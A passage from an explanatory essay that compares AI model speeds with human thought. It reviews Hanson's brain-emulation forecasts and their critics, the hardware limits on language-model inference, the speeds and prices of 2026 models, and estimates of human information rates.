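Other writers have given figures from about five to a million. Much of the disagreement comes from their forecasting different things.

Bostrom uses speed-ups of 10,000 and a million to illustrate what a very fast emulation could do, but he doesn't present either as typical. The millionfold figure is based on the speed of electronic parts, not on an estimate of the speed people would pay for.

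Forecasts for trained models are much lower. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a large language model of 2030 would think about 5 times as fast as a person, measured in words per minute, with a range from 0.5 to 20. He thought its developer could raise this to 125 times by paying five times as much for each operation. Under Hanson's cost rule, by contrast, this 25-fold speed-up would leave the price of each operation unchanged.

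Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this range on how quickly models could then read and write a page. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips make them faster, and he thought these two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

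In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional AI company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times human thinking speed by September 2027. Each copy does a year of thinking in about a week. If the computing power a copy needs rose in proportion to its speed, as Hanson assumes for emulations, the company could run 15,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed on the same hardware.

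| Forecast | Date | Kind of mind | Speed ratio | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | Brain emulation | 10,000 and a million | Examples of what fast hardware might allow |
| Hanson | 2016 | Brain emulation | About 1,000, within a factor of four | Careers that fit into one economic doubling, and talk without delay across a city |
| Steinhardt | 2023 | Language model of 2030 | 5, or 125 at a higher price | Projected words per minute |
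| Amodei | 2024 | Powerful AI, probably similar to a language model | 10 to 100 | Reading and writing speed of models at the time |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI research agents in 2027 | About 50 | Projected supply of computing power |

The lower figures describe systems that companies might run within a few years on hardware they could expect to have. Hanson describes a mature economy, perhaps a century away, that has had time to build hardware specifically for emulations. His figure could be right for that economy but still be a poor guide to how fast AI models will run in 2030.

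### Doubts about the scenario

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, rejected the growth forecast on Econlib in June 2016. He thinks political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will keep the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. In the comments, Elias Hakansson replied that an em needs little more than hardware, electricity and a connected building, and that doubling these every month seems reasonable. Caplan doesn't say which bottlenecks would limit growth or by how much. Still, Hanson's estimate relies on how quickly factories can produce machines worth as much as themselves, and permits, land and power lines may not keep up.

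Caplan also sees danger in the speed itself. If ems are as human as Hanson assumes, a small risk of conflict with humans in each em generation adds up, because many em generations fit into one human generation. If ems ran 1,000 times faster than humans, about 1,000 would fit. A 0.1% risk in each would then mean a 63% chance of at least one conflict, if the risks were independent. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two. Two years would hold about 67 generations of 30 subjective years each, which lowers the chance to about 6%. Caplan himself expects people to choose robot-like minds to emulate, which would make conflict less likely and leave humans in charge.

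Hanson often predicts what people will do from what would be most efficient. Alexander calls this a dangerous assumption in forecasting, and compares it to a prediction from 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were unnecessary. The speed estimate relies on the same assumption, that ems will settle on the most productive speed. A law, a custom or a badly chosen technical standard could keep them at another speed for a long time.

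In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson says he expects his analysis of the scenario as a whole to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% allowing for the chance that they don't. In an interview with Andy Fitch, published as *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

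Reviewers most often attack the assumption that emulations will arrive before other human-level AI. Hanson expected emulations within about a century. He asked researchers working on other kinds of AI how far their subfields had come in 20 years, and they usually answered 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Alexander points out that Hanson preferred these informal conversations to published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Hanson didn't apply the same scepticism to emulation, and Alexander found no sign that Hanson had asked a single neuroscientist about it. Alexander adds that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological counterpart. For example, they made cars without copying muscles, and the first aeroplane didn't flap its wings.

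The podcast host Jim Rutt argued to Hanson that software only partly as capable as a person can already earn money, which funds the next improvement, whereas an emulation is worth little until it works almost completely. Hanson answered that the tools for emulation would have other uses along the way, and that people might pay a great deal for a chance at immortality. He also thought that emulation mostly requires better scans, bigger computers and more models of brain cells, and that it needs fewer fundamental discoveries.

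Other software has been gaining on people partly because computer hardware keeps improving while brains don't. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson also argues that if both technologies exist, emulation would remove this advantage by putting brains on the same hardware. Something like his scenario would then require only that ems be the best choice for a substantial share of jobs. This doesn't show that emulation will come first, and language models already do a good deal of paid mental work, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

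Some critics accept that ems might come first but expect other AI to follow within hours, because a million of the best researchers could work on it at a million times human speed. Hanson replies that, by his cost rule, such a team would cost as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. In his main example, ems arrive when other AI is halfway to human ability, and the economy doubles ten more times before other AI gets the rest of the way. That takes ten months of clock time, or about ten centuries for a typical em. He doubts that ems would double the pace of AI research relative to other fields, but even if they did, he counts at least five doublings. A reviewer at Bayesian Investor gave Hanson only about a 15% chance of being right about the timing, but thought the book would be valuable if ems dominated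 the world for even one subjective decade, which takes less than four days at a thousand times human speed.

If trained models come first, only part of Hanson's reasoning applies to them. The same distance limit would apply to signals between fast models, and firms would still want to finish projects before their rivals and have one mind keep track of a large design. But a language model doesn't need to stay useful for a hundred-year career, because its developer can replace it with a newer version when the work changes. Its cost also doesn't follow Hanson's rule, since batching makes slow answers cheaper than fast ones. How fast such models run depends on what users will pay for a quicker answer and on the speed the chips allow.

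## How fast AI models run today and what limits them

In late 2026, one of the best language models writes about 50 tokens per second for a user who pays the normal price. A user who pays more can get several hundred, and chips built for speed have passed 1,000 with smaller models. The main limit on these speeds is the time it takes to move data from memory to processor and between chips, since the arithmetic takes very little time.

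### One token's path through the machine

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. A GPU keeps the weights in memory chips next to the processor, because the processor has room for only a tiny part of them. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Each layer takes up about 1.75 gigabytes, while a GPU has about 50 megabytes of on-chip cache. The processor therefore has to read the weights from memory again for every token the model generates.

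Before writing anything, the model can process all the tokens of the user's prompt at once, because it already has them. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time. For each new token, the machine reads the first layer's weights, combines them with the numbers that represent the text so far, and passes the result to the second layer, which can't start without it. After the last layer, the model picks a token and the machine starts again at the first layer. To avoid processing the whole text again, the machine stores some results for each earlier token in the KV cache, but it also has to read this cache for every new token.

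Large models run on many chips at once. Each chip holds a slice of every layer and calculates part of that layer's result. The chips must exchange and add up their parts before continuing. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer in a standard model, which makes 320 per token for a model with 80 layers.

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study by Nvidia researchers of how fast models could run on current and future chips, combine these steps in a formula:

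time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

A chip can calculate with some weights while it reads the next ones, so only the longer of the calculation time and the memory time adds to the total. Time spent waiting for other chips is extra. Davies and colleagues find that a machine serving only a few users uses 1% or less of its capacity for the main arithmetic, so memory time is nearly always the longer of the two.

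### Reading the weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second. It sets a simple lower bound:

time per token ≥ bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

An H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte, the chip needs at least 70 ÷ 3,300 seconds, or 21 milliseconds, to read them all. It has to do this for each token, so it can't write more than 47 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic is. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, does the same calculation for a chip whose 80 gigabytes of memory are full, and gets 24 milliseconds, or 42 tokens per second.

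Engineers can lower this bound by spreading the weights over more chips, which each read their own slice at the same time. Eight H100s would need only 2.7 milliseconds. Engineers can also store each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight halves the reading time, at some risk to quality.

Another way is to design the model to use only some of its weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides by Karu Sankaralingam on a University of Illinois website, lists the Chinese model Kimi K2 as having a trillion parameters but using only about 43 billion per token. At one byte per weight, that cuts the reading for each token from about 1,000 gigabytes to about 43. Sankaralingam works at Nvidia and co-wrote the paper by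 Davies and colleagues.

Cerebras avoids most of the reading by making chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory, according to the company's blog post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). The weights stay there, and tokens pass from wafer to wafer. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 23 wafers just to store them.

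### Waiting for other chips

Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges between them, so beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower. Erdil shows this with a simple model of a machine with *N* chips:

time per token = *M*/*N* + 2*c*(√*N* − 1)

Here *M* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The second term is the waiting time, which grows with √*N* because about √*N* chips take part in each exchange. The constant *c* is the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the time a message takes between neighbouring chips. For a 70-billion-parameter model with two-byte weights on H100s, *M* is about 42 milliseconds. With 320 exchanges per token and 1 microsecond per message, *c* is 0.32 milliseconds.

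| H100 chips | Reading weights | Waiting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

This hardware reaches its top speed of 235 tokens per second with about 26 chips, and renting more chips would not raise it.

The formula implies that speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. It also implies that speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the bandwidth. Erdil checked the rule for model size against speeds that companies offered on Nvidia chips in 2024. Given 400 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule predicts 135 for one with 70 billion and 56 for one with 405 billion, about what those companies achieved.

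Real exchanges also take a fixed time to start. In Erdil's full model, each multiplication takes 4 microseconds to start and each exchange takes 6.8. Over 320 exchanges, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit the 70-billion-parameter model to about 290 tokens per second even if its memory were infinitely fast.

Researchers disagree about which limit matters most. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on predicting the speed of such systems, calls it widely acknowledged that memory bandwidth limits speed when a machine serves few users. Erdil considers communication delay more important. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly chips can exchange data. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange among more than 16 chips, based on the best special-purpose hardware, and no software delays. They calculate that 128 chips could run Meta's 405-billion-parameter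 Llama 3 model at 776 tokens per second, or 1.29 milliseconds per token. The model has 126 layers with three exchanges each, so 0.57 milliseconds of that is spent waiting for exchanges. Erdil calculates a maximum of only 122 tokens per second for the same model, but he assumes older chips and Nvidia's standard communication software.

### Sharing the machine

Batching lets many users share each reading of the weights. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ per token, two for each weight. The arithmetic for one user's token therefore takes 0.07 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds. By this calculation, about 300 users could share the chip, with no noticeable slowdown for any of them, before the arithmetic took longer than the reading.

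In practice, users sharing a machine would notice the slowdown much sooner, partly because each user has a separate KV cache. For Llama 3 405B, Davies and colleagues put the cache at 15.75 gigabytes for a user whose text is 64,000 tokens long. Thirty-two such users need 504 gigabytes of cache, more than the 377 gigabytes of weights. To produce one more token for each of them, the machine has to read 2.2 times as much data as it would for a single user. Each user therefore gets less than half the speed, but the machine produces 14 times as many tokens in total.

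Serving many users at once slows mixture-of-experts models further, because different users need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, the machine reads about 3% of the experts for one user. For 32 users, it reads 1 − (31/32)³², or 64%, of them if the experts each user needs are independent of the others'. Chips also take longer to exchange results when there are more users.

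Davies and colleagues calculate that, with short texts and the same 128 chips, Llama 3 405B could write 776 tokens per second for one user or 28 tokens per second for each of about 12,000 users. Serving the larger group is 28 times slower for each person but produces more than 400 times as much text in total. An operator who wants to sell tokens cheaply will therefore run its models well below their top speed.

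### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding gets around the rule that a model can't start on a token before it has chosen the last one. It uses a second, much smaller model to guess what the large one would write. In the version Erdil describes, it works like this:

1. The small model writes a few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The large model processes all five at once, as it would a prompt, and calculates how likely it would have been to pick each of them.
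3. The machine goes through the guesses in order. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the small one gave it *q*, the machine keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least as large as *q*.
4. At the first token it rejects, the machine discards the rest and draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the small one did. Then the small model starts guessing again from there.

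The rejections and replacements exactly cancel out the small model's effect on the probabilities of the resulting text. They are the same as if the large model had written it alone, so the quality doesn't suffer. The method saves time because the large model takes hardly longer to check five tokens than to write one. In either case, it reads its weights once and goes through its exchanges once.

If the small model makes *g* guesses and the large model accepts each with probability *a*, Erdil's formula gives an average of (1 − *a*^*g*)/(1 − *a*) tokens per round. With *a* = 0.8 and five guesses, that is 3.4 tokens. If the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1, a round lasts 15 milliseconds, so each token takes an average of 4.5 milliseconds instead of 10. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, and estimates that the method could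 raise the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66% and double that of Llama 3 405B at the same cost per token.

Having the small model propose more tokens helps only up to a point. The average number of tokens produced per round can't exceed 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the acceptance rate, so the limit is five tokens at a rate of 0.8. The speed-up is smaller for text that is hard to predict.

### Speeds in 2026

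OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote about 50 tokens per second by default in September 2026, and up to 300 in October in a mode called Ultrafast. That is a sixfold gain, but Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports speeds up to eight times the standard. Either the standard speed was sometimes below 50 or the two figures come from different conditions. Ultrafast runs on ordinary Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which OpenAI sped up with better software that its own models partly wrote.

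OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) had already announced that a small group of customers could run GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Based on speeds reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (about 68 tokens per second) and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in its own fast mode (about 150). Whole tasks sped up less, by 5.6 times in one of Cerebras's tests.

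Half a year earlier, users had to accept a less capable model to get such speeds. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (February 2026) described a smaller version of a programming model that ran at more than 1,000 tokens per second, also on Cerebras chips.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, which makes their speeds hard to compare. Tests on models with public weights are more informative. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports results for Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models. The tests used a public benchmark called InferenceX, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. On Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, Jalapeño reached 694 tokens per second for one user, compared with 182 for the Nvidia system. On OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B, it reached 1,459,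 compared with 535.

The company Taalas went furthest in fitting the hardware to the model. It built a chip with an 8-billion-parameter model permanently fixed into its circuits and reported about 17,000 tokens per second. A chip like that can't switch to a better model when one comes out.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second per user | Time per token | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
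| GPT-6 Astra, default | Not public | Not stated | About 50 | 20 ms | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Not public | Nvidia Blackwell | Up to 300 | 3.3 ms | October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Not public | Cerebras | Up to 750 | 1.3 ms | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Not public | Cerebras | More than 1,000 | Under 1 ms | February 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Jalapeño | 694 | 1.44 ms | August 2026 |
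| DeepSeek R1 | 670 billion | Jalapeño | 700 | 1.43 ms | August 2026 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | Jalapeño | 1,459 | 0.69 ms | August 2026 |
| Taalas's fixed model | 8 billion | Taalas | About 17,000 | 0.06 ms | 2026 |

The companies that make or sell these systems reported nearly all of the fast results, and several are "up to" figures. Jalapeño was still in testing in August, and OpenAI planned to start using it in its data centres by the end of the year.

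At its default speed, GPT-6 Astra takes 20 milliseconds per token, the same as Erdil estimated for a large model in early 2024, when he objected to comparing clock speeds. Chips and software have improved since then, but the default service is no faster. Presumably OpenAI used most of the improvement to run more capable models and serve more people. This fits Amodei's remark that larger models and better chips had roughly cancelled each other out.

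Hardware can now take far less than the estimated 20 milliseconds per token. Jalapeño takes 1.44 milliseconds, a fourteenth of that, on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Part of the improvement comes from Kimi itself, which uses a small share of its weights for each token and stores most of them in about half a byte each. The rest comes from faster hardware and communication. In Erdil's 2025 model, the start-up delays alone would total 2.6 milliseconds for Kimi's 61 layers with four exchanges per layer, nearly twice Jalapeño's time for the whole token.

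### What speed costs

OpenAI charges more to run the same model faster. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $50 at the standard speed, $100 in Fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast. In its developer guide *Fast mode*, OpenAI promises that Fast mode will run at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes Ultrafast as a separate service for interactive applications and programming, still in an early test and open only to approved organisations.

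| GPT-6 Astra | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Price of one hour of continuous writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 50 | $50 | $9 |
| Fast | Up to 125 | $100 | Up to $45 |
| Ultrafast | Up to 300 | $300 | Up to $324 |

Ultrafast is six times as fast as the standard service and costs six times as much per token, so running it for an hour costs 36 times as much. Under Hanson's rule for emulations, an hour at six times the speed would cost only six times as much.

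Whether the extra speed is worth paying for depends on who is waiting. A 2,000-token answer takes 40 seconds and costs 10 cents at the standard speed. Fast mode cuts the wait to 16 seconds for another 10 cents, or $15 per hour of waiting avoided. Going from Fast to Ultrafast saves another 9 seconds for 40 cents more, or about $154 per hour. A firm might gladly pay that while its engineers are trying to fix a website outage, but it would make little sense for a report that nobody will read until morning.

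For some models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also charges 30% less for background requests if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% less if they can wait up to eight. The standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra is $40 per million output tokens. Its Ultrafast price is $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that. The temporary discount suggests that these prices reflect business strategy as well as hardware costs.

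Erdil tried to work out what speed ought to cost by searching, for each model, through possible numbers of chips and users to find the cheapest way to reach each speed, and then working out which speed customers would choose. The speeds on sale in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so that they would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that came twice as fast. OpenAI's prices don't fit this well, because customers with such preferences would all want Ultrafast, which costs only six times as much for tokens that arrive six times as fast. Many customers evidently have work that can wait, although OpenAI's limited capacity may also keep some of them in the slower tiers.

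Running a model slightly below its top speed can make it much more energy-efficient. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, Davies and colleagues calculate that slowing down by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, lets a machine produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. This is because serving one user leaves nearly all of the machine's arithmetic capacity idle, so it can serve a few dozen more with little delay to the first. Across models, Sankaralingam gives a smaller gain of about five times the efficiency for a 5% to 10% loss in speed.

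Better hardware can greatly reduce the efficiency lost when models run faster. OpenAI's tests on Kimi K2.5 measured how many tokens per second each system processed per kilowatt of rated chip power. The Nvidia system processed 11,862 at its most efficient setting but only 120 at its top speed of 182 tokens per second per user, a loss of 99%. Jalapeño fell from 18,195 to 6,744 at the same speed, a loss of 63%. If such chips become common, tiers like Ultrafast could get considerably cheaper.

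### How much faster models could get

Ordinary GPUs have improved slowly by this measure. Erdil estimates that each new generation from Nvidia, up to the H100, raised the speed available at a given cost per token by about 25%, so doubling the speed takes about three generations. Chips designed to avoid delays can do much better than this trend. Jalapeño, for example, ran Kimi K2.5 nearly four times as fast as Nvidia's hardware.

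Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware could easily reach more than 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. They considered several hardware designs, from the type of memory in today's GPUs to memory stacked on the processor and wafer-sized chips. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the advanced designs reached 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second. Two to four times as much bandwidth helped a great deal, but further increases helped less and less because the chips spent more time waiting for each other.

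*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) criticises the study by Davies and colleagues for starting from too weak a chip, because Nvidia's B200 can read 8 terabytes per second, not 4. However, a B200 has two processor dies and the study modelled only one, so its figure is reasonable. The paper accepts the study's main finding about communication. It predicts that going from 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per second will require both more bandwidth and exchanges that take less than a microsecond. Beyond about 20,000, models would have to stop writing strictly one token at a time.

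Sankaralingam is more optimistic, writing in slides that established technology can "easily get to 5000 user tokens/second". That figure is for GPT-OSS 120B, which uses only about 5 billion of its parameters per token. For the much larger Kimi K2, the slides give 2,600 user tokens per second on 128 GPUs. These speeds are about three and a half times what Jalapeño reached with GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5, respectively.

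The slides also give much higher speeds than the paper for some of the same models. For DeepSeek-V3 on 128 chips, the paper gives about 660 tokens per second and the slides give 2,400. On eight chips, which together read 32 terabytes per second, the paper's figure of 52 tokens per second implies reading about 600 gigabytes per token, nearly the whole model. The slides' figure of 522 implies reading about 60 gigabytes, roughly the part the model uses for one token. So most of the increase seems to come from counting the weights differently rather than from a better machine.

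Sankaralingam calls for new algorithms and more flexible hardware to reach 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second, but doesn't predict when that might happen. A rough calculation shows why better memory alone wouldn't be enough. The shortest exchange between chips that Davies and colleagues consider takes 200 nanoseconds, and they assume that time only for small groups of chips. A model with 100 layers and three exchanges per layer would spend 60 microseconds per token waiting for these exchanges. Even if reading from memory and arithmetic took no time, the model could write only about 17,000 tokens per second.

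Speculative decoding could raise that. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, it yields at most five tokens per pass, or about 83,000 tokens per second if guessing took no time. To reach 100,000, engineers would also need better guesses, fewer layers or fewer exchanges. Taalas's chip reaches 17,000 with a small model built into the silicon. Nobody has yet shown anything close to that speed with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

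## Comparing a model's speed with human thought

A model's speed advantage over a person depends on what the person is doing. Someone who speaks at 150 words per minute produces 200 tokens per minute, or about 3.3 per second, so a model that writes 50 tokens per second is 15 times as fast. Someone who types at 40 words per minute produces about 0.9 tokens per second, which makes the same model 56 times as fast.

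The table compares four human speeds with three model speeds from the previous section: GPT-6 Astra's default speed (50 tokens per second), GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed on Cerebras chips (750) and the speed of Taalas's small fixed model (17,000).

| Human activity | Tokens per second | Ratio at 50 | Ratio at 750 | Ratio at 17,000 | Tokens per second needed for a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
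| Typing at 40 words per minute | 0.9 | 56 | 840 | 19,000 | 890 |
| Typing at 120 words per minute | 2.7 | 19 | 280 | 6,400 | 2,700 |
| Speaking at 150 words per minute | 3.3 | 15 | 225 | 5,100 | 3,300 |
| Reading at 240 words per minute | 5.3 | 9 | 140 | 3,200 | 5,300 |

Some models already write a thousand times as fast as a slow typist. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, for example, writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. Only Taalas's much less capable model is a thousand times as fast as a person speaking. The ratio also depends on how fast the typist is. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words per minute on average, and a model writing 750 tokens per second is about 660 times as fast as that.

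Typing and speaking speeds leave out the time people spend working out what to write. Suppose an analyst spends two working days on a 2,000-word report. A model at 50 tokens per second can write that many words in 53 seconds, which is 1,080 times as fast. So the same model is 9 to 1,080 times as fast as a person, depending on which measure of human speed is used.

The 53 seconds don't include the model's own preparation. Reasoning models, which include most of the leading ones, write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users usually don't see it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run. If reasoning and answer tokens cost the same, as they usually do, the model writes at least 18 tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer. At that rate the report would take about 17 minutes, and the ratio would fall from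 1,080 to 57. Reasoning makes up a smaller share of the cost for tasks with long answers, so the true ratio for a report is probably between those two numbers.

### Ten bits per second

To compare a model's reasoning with a person's, we would need to know how fast people think, not only how fast they talk. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in, process and act on information at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

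Zheng and Meister count how many different things a person could do in a given time, and ignore differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An advanced typist manages 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters per word. A random letter would carry nearly 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit:

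10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

The result might only show how fast fingers can move. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at contests in which people take in information first and use it later, so that hand speed doesn't limit how fast they take it in.

| Task | Possible outcomes | Time spent taking it in | Bits per second |
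|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube, to solve it blindfolded | 2⁶⁵ | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 2²²⁶ | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 2¹⁴⁶⁷ | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Even these record performances are within about a factor of two of the typist's rate. The senses take in far more. Each eye has about 6 million cone cells, each able to transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. People use roughly one bit in every 100 million. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador described the limit to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

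If text carries 1 bit per character, a token carries about 3.75 bits, so 10 bits per second is about 2.7 tokens per second. A model would need to produce about 2,700 tokens per second to be a thousand times as fast as human thought. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by a developer at the robotics company 1X, equates 10 bits per second with one token per second, but this assumes 1,024 equally likely tokens. Tokens in ordinary text are much easier to predict, so they carry less information.

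One objection is that the estimate leaves out the brain's control of the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a brain implant company with a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, measured 10 times per second. This treats each position as independent of the last, although a bent knee will almost certainly still be bent a tenth of a second later. In any case, little of this control matters for desk work.

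The human rate also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second counting its sounds but only about 13 counting its words. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. If the human rate is 40 bits per second, a model would need to produce nearly 11,000 tokens per second, instead of 2,700, to be a thousand times faster.

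A bigger problem for comparing minds is that bits measure a person's choice, not the thinking behind it. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits. If the player thinks for ten minutes first, the rate is 0.008 bits per second, more than a thousand times lower than the typist's, although the player is surely thinking harder. Ten bits per second is better understood as a rough upper limit on how quickly people can turn information into decisions.

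### Whether harder problems take more tokens

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) measured thinking more directly, by comparing the time people need for a problem with the number of tokens a reasoning model uses on it. According to Michalowski's *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and models the same seven types of problem. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. Both needed the most for ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

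Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main results for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between the number of tokens and human response times averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and was 0.97 between types, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the six types for which the paper lists the number of participants, it ranged from 24 for logic puzzles called syllogisms to 310 for problems about how objects relate to each other.

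The 0.97 correlation comes from only seven averages, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation within a type unexplained. Even with a perfect correlation, we wouldn't know how many tokens equal a second of human thought. If another model used ten times as many tokens on every problem, its correlation with human times would be the same, but it would take ten times as long to answer if it generated tokens at the same speed.

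Critics doubt that the tokens reflect necessary work. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied how much reasoning the model GPT-OSS-120B wrote, including none, on six of the seven types of problem. Its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. They suggest that models have learned to write more about harder problems because their training data pairs such problems with longer solutions.

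Hu and Wang ran the same six tasks on GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The correlation between types of problem was about 0.89 each time. They also compared easier and harder sums, such as adding two numbers or three, and the harder ones took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. I think this makes it unlikely that the tokens are padding. But the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote for arithmetic problems, and Hu and Wang didn't repeat the test without written reasoning, so they haven't shown that the models needed all those tokens.

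The relationship between human effort and the number of tokens a model uses also varies with the task and the model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that the two were related on problems that involve choosing the most plausible explanation, even after allowing for the length of the question. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that people took longer and models reasoned more when decisions about which online posts to remove were harder. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general match between tokens and human effort. Hu and Wang also cite an experiment in which the average correlation was 0.34 for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

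### How tokens mislead

Measuring speed in tokens per second can make a model look faster than it is, because the model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens where a person simply sees the answer. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens for each step of a decision task, even at low effort. At 50 tokens per second, that is 4 to 10 seconds per step. In a test with 400 questions about eye health, reported in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a typical answer took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the model and the instructions. One small model used up to 22,309 tokens and up to 462 seconds, nearly eight minutes, on a single answer.

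Counting words can also make people look slower than they are. An engineer may study a drawing for an hour and then write one sentence about what is wrong with it, which comes to perhaps 20 tokens for an hour's work. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, argue that even logical reasoning does not take place in ordinary language. If so, the engineer was not thinking in words that we could convert into tokens.

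A model's written reasoning may be an equally poor record of its actual computation. De Varda told Michalowski that the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the computation probably happens in a more abstract form.

### Timing the same task

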